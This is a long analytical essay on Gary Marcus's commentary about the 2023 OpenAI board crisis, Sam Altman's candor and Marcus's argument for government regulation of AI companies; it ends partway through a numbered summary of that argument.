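# Gary Marcus's Substack commentary on the OpenAI board crisis and its aftermath

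## The firing of Sam Altman and what Marcus wrote that week

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. He founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later bought, and he writes a Substack newsletter called Marcus on AI. For years his main complaint was technical. Large language models, the kind of system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of writing, and Marcus doubted that making them bigger would ever make them reason reliably. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly mocked such skepticism. On 16 May 2023 the two men testified beside each other, under oath, at a US Senate hearing on AI.

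Six months later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Marcus posted throughout the crisis and kept returning to it for years, eventually arguing that the board had told the truth about Altman and that AI companies cannot regulate themselves. In his posts from that week, he was more tentative about Altman and wrote mainly about who really controlled OpenAI.

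### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly a machine that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Trying to build one took far more computing power than donations could buy, so in 2019 the founders set up a profit-making company under the nonprofit, on terms that OpenAI (2019) published in *OpenAI LP*. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which was 100 times the original investment for the first investors, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. All of them signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even at the cost of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might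 conflict.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) were co-founders of OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority of the board could add or remove directors, and, as the article *Non-profit motives* pointed out that week, the board answered only to itself. Altman held no shares in OpenAI directly and liked to cite the board as the check on his power. "The board can fire me," he told Bloomberg that summer. "I think that's important."

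Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI, though it had so far delivered only part of that, and it supplied the computing power OpenAI ran on. It had no seat on the board. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, up from $29 billion in April. The six board members, who had a duty to humanity, were formally in charge, but the staff and Microsoft held most of what the company needed to keep going.

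### Five days in November

Fortune (2023) reported Brockman's account that Sutskever asked Altman to join a video call at noon on Friday, 17 November, and that the board fired him there. Brockman was not on the call. The directors wrote in the announcement from OpenAI (2023) that, after a "deliberative review process", they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They wrote that this had hindered the board's work and that they no longer had confidence in him, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chairman but was to keep his job. He quit within hours, and three senior scientists also resigned. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7 percent, cutting its market value by nearly $47 billion.

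With no example to go on, people guessed why Altman had been fired. Robison (2023) collected some of the first theories in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. A Semafor reporter had found that Altman was raising a separate investment fund, and the technology journalist Kara Swisher had heard of a split between the profit and nonprofit camps. Under one of Marcus's posts that day, a reader suspected the cause was Altman's recent promise to cover customers' costs in copyright lawsuits. Another joked that the directors had fired Altman immediately after reading Marcus's newsletter.

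The joke had some basis. The day before, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* (2023), Marcus had celebrated a talk in Cambridge at which Altman conceded that language models alone could achieve only so much, calling it the "sweetest vindication of all".

On the Friday, Marcus guessed that the board had fired Altman over an undisclosed conflict of interest. In his restatement a few days later, the directors already knew that Altman was involved in many companies, but had learned something about one of them, decided that it conflicted with OpenAI's mission, and felt that he had not properly disclosed it. Marcus inferred this from the wording of the candor statement, without inside knowledge, and said so: "I don't know if it's correct, but that remains my theory." His reading was reasonable, since a complaint about candor implies that someone withheld something. Every's *The case against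 Sam Altman* also raised a possible conflict, pointing out that OpenAI's own venture fund had led an investment round in a company of which Altman was a major shareholder. Books and sworn testimony later provided evidence against which to check Marcus's theory.

In a second post that Friday, Marcus wrote that if control of such a prominent AI company could change overnight, nobody should judge its trustworthiness "based simply on a vibe about their CEO". One reader replied that the sudden change was a sign of health, because the danger is power that never changes hands.

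Altman said that some of the directors phoned him on Saturday morning to ask whether he would consider returning. Marcus, who stressed that he was guessing from outside, thought the board never wanted him back and that the pressure came from employees and investors. By Sunday, 19 November, Bloomberg was reporting that Altman would probably return and that the directors would have to leave. Altman had told investors that he wanted a new board and governance structure.

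That night the talks collapsed. The board replaced Murati, who had been pushing for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. In a short bulletin, *Everybody's out*, Marcus guessed that "Sam's bluff was called". He expected many employees to leave and thought the $86 billion share sale was unlikely to close.

Microsoft then offered Altman a job, and more than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there unless the board took him back. Microsoft agreed to match their pay. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, withdrew his support for it. The directors still had all their legal powers, but if they used them they would soon be governing a company with almost no staff. *OpenAI was never going to save us from the robot apocalypse* (2023) said Microsoft was about to "effectively buy OpenAI for $0".

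Late on Tuesday, 21 November, the board agreed to Altman's return as chief executive under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, as chair; Larry Summers, an economist and former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Altman also made concessions. He had asked for a board seat but did not get one, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Confino (2023) in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’*. Brockman lost his seat as well, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

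### The argument of 19 November

Marcus made his most important argument of the week on the Sunday, before the talks broke down. He had been reading an analysis by Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, who called OpenAI's structure "basically a time bomb". Kahn argued that by relying on one company for most of its cash and computing, OpenAI had in effect given that company control, though no rule granted it. Marcus wrote that he felt sick to his stomach. *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) quoted the post at length in Fortune the same day.

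Marcus's argument starts from OpenAI's original bargain, in which a board "with no financial interest was supposed to look out for humanity" and whatever the profit-making company did was supposed to serve the nonprofit. The board then used its strongest power and removed the chief executive. That threatened the company's value, so the employees and investors, who were "nominally subordinate" to the board, tried to remove the directors and reverse their decision. Marcus expected them to win quickly, which would mean that they had power over the board, the opposite of the arrangement on paper. "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog," he wrote, and this might endanger the mission "if there was any substance at all to the Board's concerns".

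Marcus's argument does not depend on whether Altman had lied to anyone, so later findings about his honesty could not refute it. Even if Altman had been candid and the directors had misjudged him, they would still have had the right to decide, and the people they were meant to control would still have overturned their decision. Altman's conduct matters only in the last clause, where Marcus turns from who held power to how much harm the reversal might do, and the "if" there leaves the question of his conduct open. The argument could not, however, show that the board had been right to fire him.

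The argument is weaker on motive. Marcus called the winning side "financially-interested stakeholders", and the employees did have money at stake, with a share sale weeks away. But that does not prove they acted for money, and three days later Marcus himself spoke of "the employees' love for Sam". Their motive hardly matters to the narrow point about control, because a board that cannot survive a mass walkout has lost control whatever the reason for the walkout. It does matter when choosing a remedy, because stricter limits on who may own shares would do little to prevent a walkout driven by loyalty.

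The harder objection is that the old board brought the defeat on itself. Zvi Mowshowitz compared two readings in *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, a blog post surveying the reactions. The philosopher Toby Ord held that everyone now knew the board could not fire Altman. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, answered that they had learned only that the staff would not go along with the firing "absent some good supporting arguments from the board". Mowshowitz agreed with Bensinger, and Shear's response that week supports them. The old board had picked Shear itself, yet he threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account on the education site DeepLearning.AI. Marcus had shown that this board could not keep Altman out without offering reasons. A board that explained itself might have done better, but nobody tested that.

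Marcus returned to OpenAI's structure in a post arguing that its $86 billion valuation was far too high. He gave five reasons. First, the value lay in the people, and 750 engineers at a generous $10 million each came to only $7.5 billion. Second, nobody had solved the problem of language models making things up. Third, OpenAI had no clear business model. Fourth, language models alone could not be made to follow human values reliably, so OpenAI would one day have to choose between its mission and its product. Fifth, the nonprofit hybrid "was always a ticking time bomb", because the people making money and the people charged with safety were bound to conflict, which made the drama "an accident waiting to happen". He thought the investors in the share sale would probably back out and "may have just dodged a bullet".

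Marcus was soon proved wrong about the price. Mowshowitz wrote that he would happily invest at an $86 billion valuation if he could and thought it ethical, and he cited the financial columnist Matt Levine as saying that the valuation in the coming sale had not changed. Marcus's point about the hybrid is a separate claim, since a company can answer to two masters who want different things and still be worth a great deal.

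### Glad of the outcome, wrong about the future

Marcus was pleased by Altman's return, surprisingly, given his Sunday post. He wrote in *OpenAI is back in business* that he was glad the company was running again and that D'Angelo had stayed, and that he expected the two new directors to be neutral. He was "bummed" that there were no women on the board. "We may never fully know what happened," he added, and the most important thing was that OpenAI stick to its original mission.

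Marcus explained his change of mood in an email to Angus Colwell of the Spectator on 22 November. He had feared a rout but now saw a compromise. Altman had given up his board seat, "at least temporarily", and agreed to an investigation, while D'Angelo, who seemed to Marcus the firmest voice on the other side, remained. Marcus called it "a very good outcome" with "more checks and balances", and said that people had "unfairly vilified" the old board.

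Some of that was generous. Three of the four directors who had voted for the firing were gone, which was close to what he had predicted with alarm on Sunday. Confino noted that Summers had been an adviser since 2011 to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI. This does not show that Summers was partial, but the original idea was to have directors with no such ties. "Temporarily" was accurate, since OpenAI's website lists Altman as a director again, alongside D'Angelo.

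Colwell had also interviewed Marcus at length. In *‘I was astounded’*, the fuller British version, Colwell explained that they spoke the night before Altman's return, when Altman was still on his way to Microsoft and most of the staff were threatening to go with him. The Spectator Australia's *‘OpenAI is likely to fail now’* (2023) appeared on 22 November and opened with Altman's return that morning, so the prediction in its headline reads as though Marcus made it after the return.

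Marcus argued, as he had in the valuation post, that "the die was cast" once OpenAI had taken money from powerful investors, and he regarded the hybrid as "a failed experiment". He was not entirely sorry, because if OpenAI dropped out, others might explore a wider range of ideas than scaling up language models. But he disliked the idea of its talent going to Microsoft, which had recently dismissed a team working on AI ethics. He also told Colwell that the past few days had shown it would be absurd to let AI companies regulate themselves, an argument he later developed.

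The forecast failed almost as soon as it was published. OpenAI is still in business in late 2026. OpenAI's *Our structure* values a 26 percent stake at about $130 billion after a reorganization in October 2025, which implies a value of roughly $500 billion for the company. That is nearly six times the price Marcus had thought too high. His claim about the "failed experiment" holds up a little better, since the same reorganization removed the caps on returns and gave investors ordinary shares, though the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them.

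Marcus was still undecided about Altman himself. When Colwell asked whether he believed Altman's claim to put safety first, Marcus answered that the move to Microsoft "suggests otherwise", then added, "let's see how it plays out". He doubted a rumor that an alarming technical advance had prompted the firing, because in that case the directors could have sat down with Altman and discussed a change of strategy. Because the firing was so sudden, he suspected an immediate trigger, more likely a business dealing. Yet on Thanksgiving, the day after his email, he acknowledged in *About that OpenAI breakthrough* that the directors might really have been worried about a new technique called Q*, among other things, though he was not impressed by the technique himself.

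By 2026, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus was describing distrust of Altman as "a central subtheme" of his newsletter, which it had become after the crisis. In *Not consistently candid*, from December 2023, he admitted that "for a little while she even had me going", referring to Swisher's version of events, in which an incompetent board had staged a coup over a mere difference of opinion. He wrote that his doubts began on the Sunday of the negotiations, when a journalist reported that Altman was holding out for a statement absolving him of wrongdoing, though he still thought this demand might be standard procedure. By his own account, the evidence that persuaded him came out after 20 November.

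## The argument that the board meant what it said, December 2023 to May 2024

*Not consistently candid*, published in December 2023, about two weeks after Altman's return, defends what Marcus called "a really dopey" theory, that the old board had told the truth. He had left that question open in November. Marcus thought nearly everyone had brushed off the board's statement about Altman's candor, which was its public reason for firing him.

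Marcus set this theory against three popular alternatives. Posts on X blamed D'Angelo over a supposed conflict of interest. Marcus called this "the Po theory", presumably after Poe, the chatbot service run by D'Angelo's company, Quora. Swisher said a disastrous board had staged a palace coup over a difference of opinion. The technology writer Mike Solana offered the third theory, which Marcus mockingly paraphrased as essentially that Toner was a communist. When she left the board, Toner responded to speculation about her motives by writing on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023).

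Marcus objected that none of the three allowed for the board having "a legitimate point". The objection is fair to the theories about D'Angelo and Toner, which replace the stated reason for the firing with a hidden one. It is less fair to Swisher, because directors can bungle a firing and still tell the truth about their reasons.

### Reading the terms of the settlement

Marcus drew most of his evidence from the terms of Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman later defended him on X. Marcus also doubted that Altman would have given up his own board seat and Brockman's, and accepted an inquiry, if the complaint had been baseless.

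Altman's defense of D'Angelo is good evidence against the conflict-of-interest theory, since Altman had more reason than anyone to believe it. It is of little use in judging whether Altman was candid with the board, because the two sides may have kept D'Angelo for continuity or as a condition of a deal, regardless of whether his vote to fire Altman was justified.

The lost seats are weaker evidence than Marcus supposed. The old board could hold out for concessions because it had the legal power to refuse a deal, whether or not its complaint was sound. Brockman's seat is especially weak evidence about Altman's honesty, since the directors had removed Brockman as chairman while planning to keep him as an employee. Altman also got what he most wanted. He testified in 2026 that he would return only if the old board left and a new one came in that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino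 Voice (2026). He regained his own seat in March 2024 after an inquiry, which should count in his favor if giving it up counted against him.

Marcus allowed that Altman "could be innocent of the charges, whatever they were", and a person who expects to clear his name has every reason to accept an inquiry. Together, the terms support Marcus's most modest claim, that there was something that at least looked like a legitimate complaint, but not his statement that every new fact since 20 November had favored the board.

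An article by Charles Duhigg in The New Yorker was better evidence that the directors meant what they said, because it reported what they had been thinking. Marcus valued it as the first direct insight into their reasons since the candor statement, and he later listed the magazine among the outlets that had documented Altman's "deceitful moves against Toner". The article could not settle whether the directors were right about Altman, because they were his accusers.

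### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Marcus added an example he had witnessed himself, at the Senate hearing in May 2023. He recalled Senator John Kennedy asking Altman about his stake in OpenAI. In the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Kennedy asked more broadly whether Altman made a lot of money. "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance," Altman replied. "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy said, "Really?" and Altman said yes. When Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman answered, "I'm doing this because I love it." Altman had brought up equity himself, and Kennedy's "Really?" gave him a chance to qualify what he had said.

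Marcus found out that Altman had an indirect stake in OpenAI through his interest in Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, which owned part of OpenAI. Marcus called Altman's Senate answer "only half the truth" and guessed that the stake was worth tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI described the stake as a "small investment", and Marcus asked the company to disclose how much it was worth.

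The guess remains unconfirmed. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026), citing one unnamed source, put Y Combinator's whole stake at about 0.6 percent of OpenAI, worth over $5 billion at an $852 billion valuation. At the late 2023 valuation of $86 billion, 0.6 percent would have been worth about $516 million, and Altman would have needed about a tenth of that to have $50 million. Y Combinator's percentage may have been higher then, since new investors usually dilute earlier ones. The calculation still lacks the size of Altman's share.

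Altman had also once held a second indirect stake, through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. According to All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia*, he sold it and later disclosed it in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss. That stake supports Marcus's case only if Altman still had it when he testified.

Altman's answer was true in the usual sense of the words. He owned no shares in OpenAI directly, and a company spokesman, Steve Sharpe, told Fortune (2024) that he had none of the profit-participation units that some employees received as equity-like pay. The fair complaint is about what Altman left out. Someone who hears that a chief executive earns only enough for health insurance and has no equity will conclude that he gains nothing when the company grows, and Kennedy's joke about an agent suggests that he drew that conclusion. "Half the truth"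 therefore seems about right. By May 2024 Marcus was writing that Altman had "lied by omission", a stronger charge because it requires an intention to mislead. Marcus argued that Altman must have known about the indirect stake, but that does not establish why he failed to mention it.

Altman gave his explanation under oath in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against him and the company. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he confirmed the Y Combinator interest. He conceded that he had not mentioned it to the Senate, but said people understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". According to the exchange reproduced by Powered by AI, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor. Altman's lawyers later accused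 Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination, according to Tech Brew. Altman's explanation is plausible as an account of how investors talk, but it does not make his answer more complete for a senator who was asking about money.

WIRED had just reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a startup in which Altman had invested. Marcus wrote that Altman should also have told the Senate about the deal if he was already working on it in May. Gizmodo dated the deal to 2019, so it existed by then. But Kennedy had asked about Altman's income, and a supplier contract is only distantly related to that.

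### The fund in Altman's name

Another undisclosed interest came to light in February 2024, when Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported that Altman, rather than OpenAI or its nonprofit, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI had launched the fund in late 2021 to invest in other AI companies, and it had $175 million in commitments, some of them from Microsoft. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI had wanted to start quickly, that putting the fund "in Sam's name" was the easiest way, and that the arrangement was always temporary. OpenAI did not answer when Axios asked what would have happened to the fund if Altman had stayed fired, and whether any contract would have stopped him from keeping it.

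A regulatory filing of 29 March ended Altman's ownership and control of the fund. Quartz quoted an OpenAI statement that the arrangement had "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that he never received money from the fund. He said he had held the position temporarily because he was the only executive team member without OpenAI equity, and anyone else holding it would have caused adverse consequences (Lopatto, 2026).

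Marcus added the fund to his list of things Altman had kept from the Senate. It fits that list less well than the Y Combinator stake, because the fund invested in other startups and owning it did not give Altman equity in OpenAI. The stronger objection is about control, since for more than two years Altman personally owned a fund bearing OpenAI's name while the board was supposed to be able to dismiss him as chief executive. Marcus welcomed Altman's "divestment" as breaking news at the end of May and asked whether Altman had profited. By then the change was two months old, and OpenAI had already denied that Altman had any financial interest.

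None of these examples bears directly on the candor statement, which was about what Altman told his directors. They might show a habit of leaving things out, but what he said to a senator is weak evidence of what he said to the board.

### What WilmerHale found

The new board's inquiry looked at Altman's dealings with the old board. A special committee of directors hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

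Some of the findings helped the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the candor statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. It also ruled out several rumored causes: worries about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and partners.

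WilmerHale's other findings helped Altman. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in him and Brockman and returned Altman to the board. It also added three other directors, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

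A law firm that had read the documents for a board friendly to Altman concluded that the candor statement was not a cover story. This was the best evidence yet for the theory Marcus had called dopey. But the statement could describe the directors' reasons accurately even if they had misjudged Altman. Gerut (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI "stopped short of explaining what the 'loss of trust' stemmed from".

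The phrase about removal is ambiguous too. A board with broad discretion seldom has to fire anyone, and conduct that does not compel a dismissal may still justify one. The argument that WilmerHale must have found no lies, because lying to a board would surely require dismissal, therefore rests on too strong a reading of "mandate".

### The voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson's

Marcus gave his verdict without waiting for a fuller account. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT whose voice, Sky, reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, the actress who voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. After a backlash, OpenAI withdrew Sky and denied imitating her. Johansson soon said that Altman had twice asked to license her voice and she had refused both times. Altman told Fortune (2024) that the voice "was never intended to resemble hers", that OpenAI had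 cast another actress before contacting Johansson, and that he was sorry the company had not communicated better.

In *The OpenAI board was right*, Marcus called the denial a lie. He pointed out that Altman had posted a reference to *Her* within hours of the demonstration, and argued that Altman therefore "knew perfectly well what the character sounded like". He said the episode formed "a pattern" with the Senate answer and what he called Altman's "lies about Helen Toner".

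Evidence published within days weakened the charge. The Washington Post examined documents from OpenAI and interviewed several people involved in the casting. According to the reprint in The Spokesman-Review, *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, the casting call asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices, and did not ask for a copy of Johansson. Android Authority (2024) noted that OpenAI had hired the actress months before Altman approached Johansson, but added that lawyers thought Johansson might still have a case.

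OpenAI supplied the documents, which is a reason for some caution, but they are strong evidence against the simplest accusation, that the company hired an imitator after Johansson turned it down. They don't show whether anyone liked the voice because of the resemblance, and Altman's own post had invited the comparison. But Marcus's argument did not distinguish between noticing a likeness and planning it. The better-founded criticism was again about an omission. Johansson's account of the two approaches was relevant evidence "that the company never shared", as Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* observed. Of the three items in Marcus's pattern, only the one about Toner concerned the board, and no director had yet described it publicly at length.

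### Toner's account and the quarrel with Swisher

Toner did so on 28 May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company, and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She gave three examples:

- The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter.
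- On several occasions Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so that they could hardly tell how well these worked.
- After Toner co-published a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board.

Toner said the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman by the time of the dispute over the paper. He had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, but eventually all four directors who voted to fire him concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the interview (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the 2026 trial, Altman refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication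 and a breakdown in trust.

This was much better evidence than anything Marcus had offered before. Toner had served on the board, put her name to the claims, and described Altman's dealings with the board itself. Her ChatGPT example accuses Altman of not informing the board, while the other two make the more serious allegation that he told directors things that were untrue. In May 2024 the public had no document to check those two against. Toner also said that she could not share all her examples.

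Marcus saw the podcast as vindication and used it to hit back at Kara Swisher. In *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, he wrote that she had blocked him on X for supporting the directors. He quoted her as writing, "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery," and said she believed that Altman was basically innocent and that the board had no legitimate reason to question his candor. He also accused her of protecting a friend. Altman had interviewed her on her book tour, and Marcus, crediting the writer Paris Marx with the point, thought she should have disclosed the friendship and stayed out of the story. He added that, to his knowledge, she had not commented publicly on Toner's account.

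Apart from that quotation, this account of Swisher's position comes from an opponent. Her early reporting of a split between OpenAI's profit and nonprofit camps does fit the idea of a difference of opinion. WilmerHale's findings support Marcus on one point and Swisher on another. The finding about lost trust goes against the claim that the directors merely disagreed with Altman about strategy. But the directors also skipped a full inquiry, told no key stakeholders and failed to foresee the upheaval, so they deserved much of Swisher's insult. Marcus declared "End of story", but the podcast had answered only the half of her case about the board's reasons.

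### Taylor and Summers reply

Within days, Taylor and Summers published a rebuttal in The Economist to an article there by Toner and McCauley and to Toner's remarks in the press. They wrote that WilmerHale's review had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman, and they quoted its finding that ruled out product safety, the pace of development and other concerns as reasons for his removal. They added that ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

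Marcus replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that Taylor and Summers were attacking a straw man. The old board had said that it could not rely on Altman's candor, he argued, and had never said that an immediate safety problem caused the firing. He added that Taylor and Summers had left out the most important part of WilmerHale's findings, the breakdown in trust.

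Marcus was right on this central point. In OpenAI's published summary, the sentence that Taylor and Summers quoted comes immediately before one attributing the decision to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". A reader who saw only the first sentence would think WilmerHale had dismissed the old board's complaint, when it had found that the complaint was the real reason for the firing. Taylor and Summers had some reason to discuss safety, because rumors of an alarming technical advance had circulated since November and one of Toner's examples involved safety processes. But misleading directors about safety procedures is a failure of candor even if every product is safe.

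Their reply about ChatGPT had a similar gap. The age of the underlying model may explain why Altman thought the release unremarkable, but Toner complained that nobody told the board. Marcus made a related point against an anonymous critic on X. He wrote that the older model was a tool for programmers, whereas ChatGPT was a consumer product, and the board should have known it was coming.

Marcus overreached when he wrote that Taylor and Summers "didn't address trust at all". They never used the word "candor", but they called Altman highly forthcoming, which amounts to calling him candid. Marcus should have answered their testimony by pointing out that they had dealt with Altman after he had won, as directors of a board he found acceptable, so their experience could not establish how he had treated the previous board.

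He also argued that because OpenAI had not said the breakdown was "purely in the Board's imagination", "we can safely conclude" that Altman's actions played at least some part in it. This is a weak argument, because a company summarizing a confidential legal review may leave things out for legal or diplomatic reasons, and an omission could as easily hurt Altman's opponents as protect him. The conclusion is probably true anyway, because it is so modest. WilmerHale would hardly have considered whether Altman's conduct required his removal if no conduct had been in question. But "some part" could mean tactlessness, poor communication or deliberate deceit, and only deceit would justify Toner's word "lying".

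The exchange changed Marcus's view of the new board more than his view of Altman. In November he had expected Taylor and Summers to be neutral and welcomed the settlement for its checks and balances, but he wrote that their article had made him "lose confidence in the new board", which he called the "last and only line of defense" if Altman chose to do something dangerous for economic reasons. He argued that if OpenAI could not assemble a board that respected its founding promises, it should dissolve the nonprofit, as the advocacy group Public Citizen had already demanded.

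## The step from one company to a demand for outside regulation

Marcus reached his conclusion about the industry before he had made up his mind about Altman. He told The Spectator Australia during the crisis that AI companies "can't even govern themselves". He wanted government to step in, with advice from scientists and civil society. He liked two proposals in the US Senate, a bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar and, his favorite, a proposal by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. As he described it, the Hawley and Blumenthal proposal dealt with checking that a model's benefits outweighed its risks before wide release, and reviewing the model again afterward. Congress passed neither proposal. Marcus had doubted that either would get through because Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had stressed innovation more than safety.

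Marcus supported regulation before the crisis. He had discussed a specialist AI agency with Senator Richard Durbin at the May 2023 hearing, as he recalled in Hendrix's interview *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024). The firing gave him a new argument for regulation. His earlier support does not count against that argument, but it is a reason to check whether the crisis supports as much as he wanted it to.

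### Three of OpenAI's promises

Marcus made the fuller case in May 2024 in *What should we learn from OpenAI’s mistakes and broken promises?* His nine examples, which he called a small sample, are uneven. One is an awkward interview that Murati gave about training data, which broke no promise. Three others bear directly on whether a company can restrain itself.

Citing a report by Jeremy Kahn in Fortune, Marcus wrote that OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its efforts to AI safety and never delivered. He was right in substance but careless in describing the pledge, which was narrower. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Kahn's sources told him that the team responsible never got close to that share. Only ten months of the four years had passed, but OpenAI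 had already broken up the team that was meant to use the computing power.

His next example was the exit agreements. Kelsey Piper had reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticize OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologized and said he had not known about the clause, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Marcus pointed out that Altman had signed the incorporation papers that made the clause possible. Strictly speaking, OpenAI broke no promise here, but the agreements matter more to the case against self-regulation than the computing pledge, because former employees are often the only people who can tell outsiders when a company's internal checks have stopped working.

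The last of the three goes back to 2016, when Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect members of a governance board. No such election took place. In 2023 OpenAI paid outside teams to test ways of collecting public views on how its models should behave, but the people consulted got no vote. Marcus called the remark a "key promise", which is too strong for a plan mentioned in an interview. Still, OpenAI's directors answer to no electorate, although Altman once thought they should.

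Marcus concluded from his list that nobody should fully trust OpenAI, and more generally that wealth or success doesn't prove a person is trustworthy. He compared the mistake of thinking it does to the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone attractive in one respect is good in others. He was especially annoyed with the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had "personally courted" Altman for an AI safety board when most of the facts on the list were already public.

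Marcus took what he considered the most important lesson from an article that Toner and McCauley, both former OpenAI directors, published in The Economist the same day. Based on their experience there, they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments therefore had to regulate AI companies. They accepted that some people in the industry were making sincere efforts, but thought those efforts could not be enforced without outside oversight. An honest chief executive would also face pressure to make a profit, so their conclusion could hold even if Taylor and Summers were right about Altman's candor.

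Marcus added that governments could not be trusted either. He wrote that most lacked the expertise and that lobbying was so pervasive that "regulatory capture is the default", meaning that companies usually end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. He credited the point to the artist Karla Ortiz. Toner and McCauley had also warned lawmakers about capture, so his warning added less than he suggested. But he was more insistent than they were about the remedy, which was to give independent scientists "a real voice" and get citizens to speak up.

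### *Taming Silicon Valley*

In August 2024 Marcus made the argument in a Guardian essay about Altman's growing power, concluding that the public could not trust privately held AI companies to govern themselves. His book *Taming Silicon Valley*, published on 17 September, included a list of remedies.

Marcus's main proposal was a permanent federal agency for AI. He told Hendrix that Congress was too slow to write a new law for each new model. He compared this to drug regulation, where nobody would want senators studying trial data to decide whether the weight-loss drug Wegovy was safe. The Food and Drug Administration does that job for medicines. He praised the Federal Trade Commission's work on fraud but thought existing law left too many gaps. Defamation law, for instance, usually considers the speaker's intent, which a chatbot doesn't have.

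He also wanted companies to test the risks and benefits of their systems before wide release and to disclose what they had trained them on, so that writers and artists could be paid. He wanted government to fund research into other kinds of AI and the tax system to reward socially useful products. The Deep View's *Gary Marcus on fighting for a positive AI future* also lists among his proposals legal liability for developers, data and privacy rights, public education about AI and international governance. According to Best of AI's *AI scholar Gary Marcus makes a strong case for an AI regulatory agency*, he favored repealing or rewriting Section 230, the American law that shields online services from responsibility for what their users post. He suggested that citizens could boycott generative AI until companies paid for the work they used.

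Marcus's demand for regulation rests partly on his technical opinions. He hoped regulation would push the industry away from large language models, which in 2024 he thought had made no real progress on reasoning for two years. That view has held up poorly, since later models reason far better. But the case for an agency does not depend on it, because more capable systems can do more damage.

### The inference and its weak points

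Marcus never laid his argument out formally. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI had unusually strong internal checks, including a nonprofit board that could fire the chief executive.
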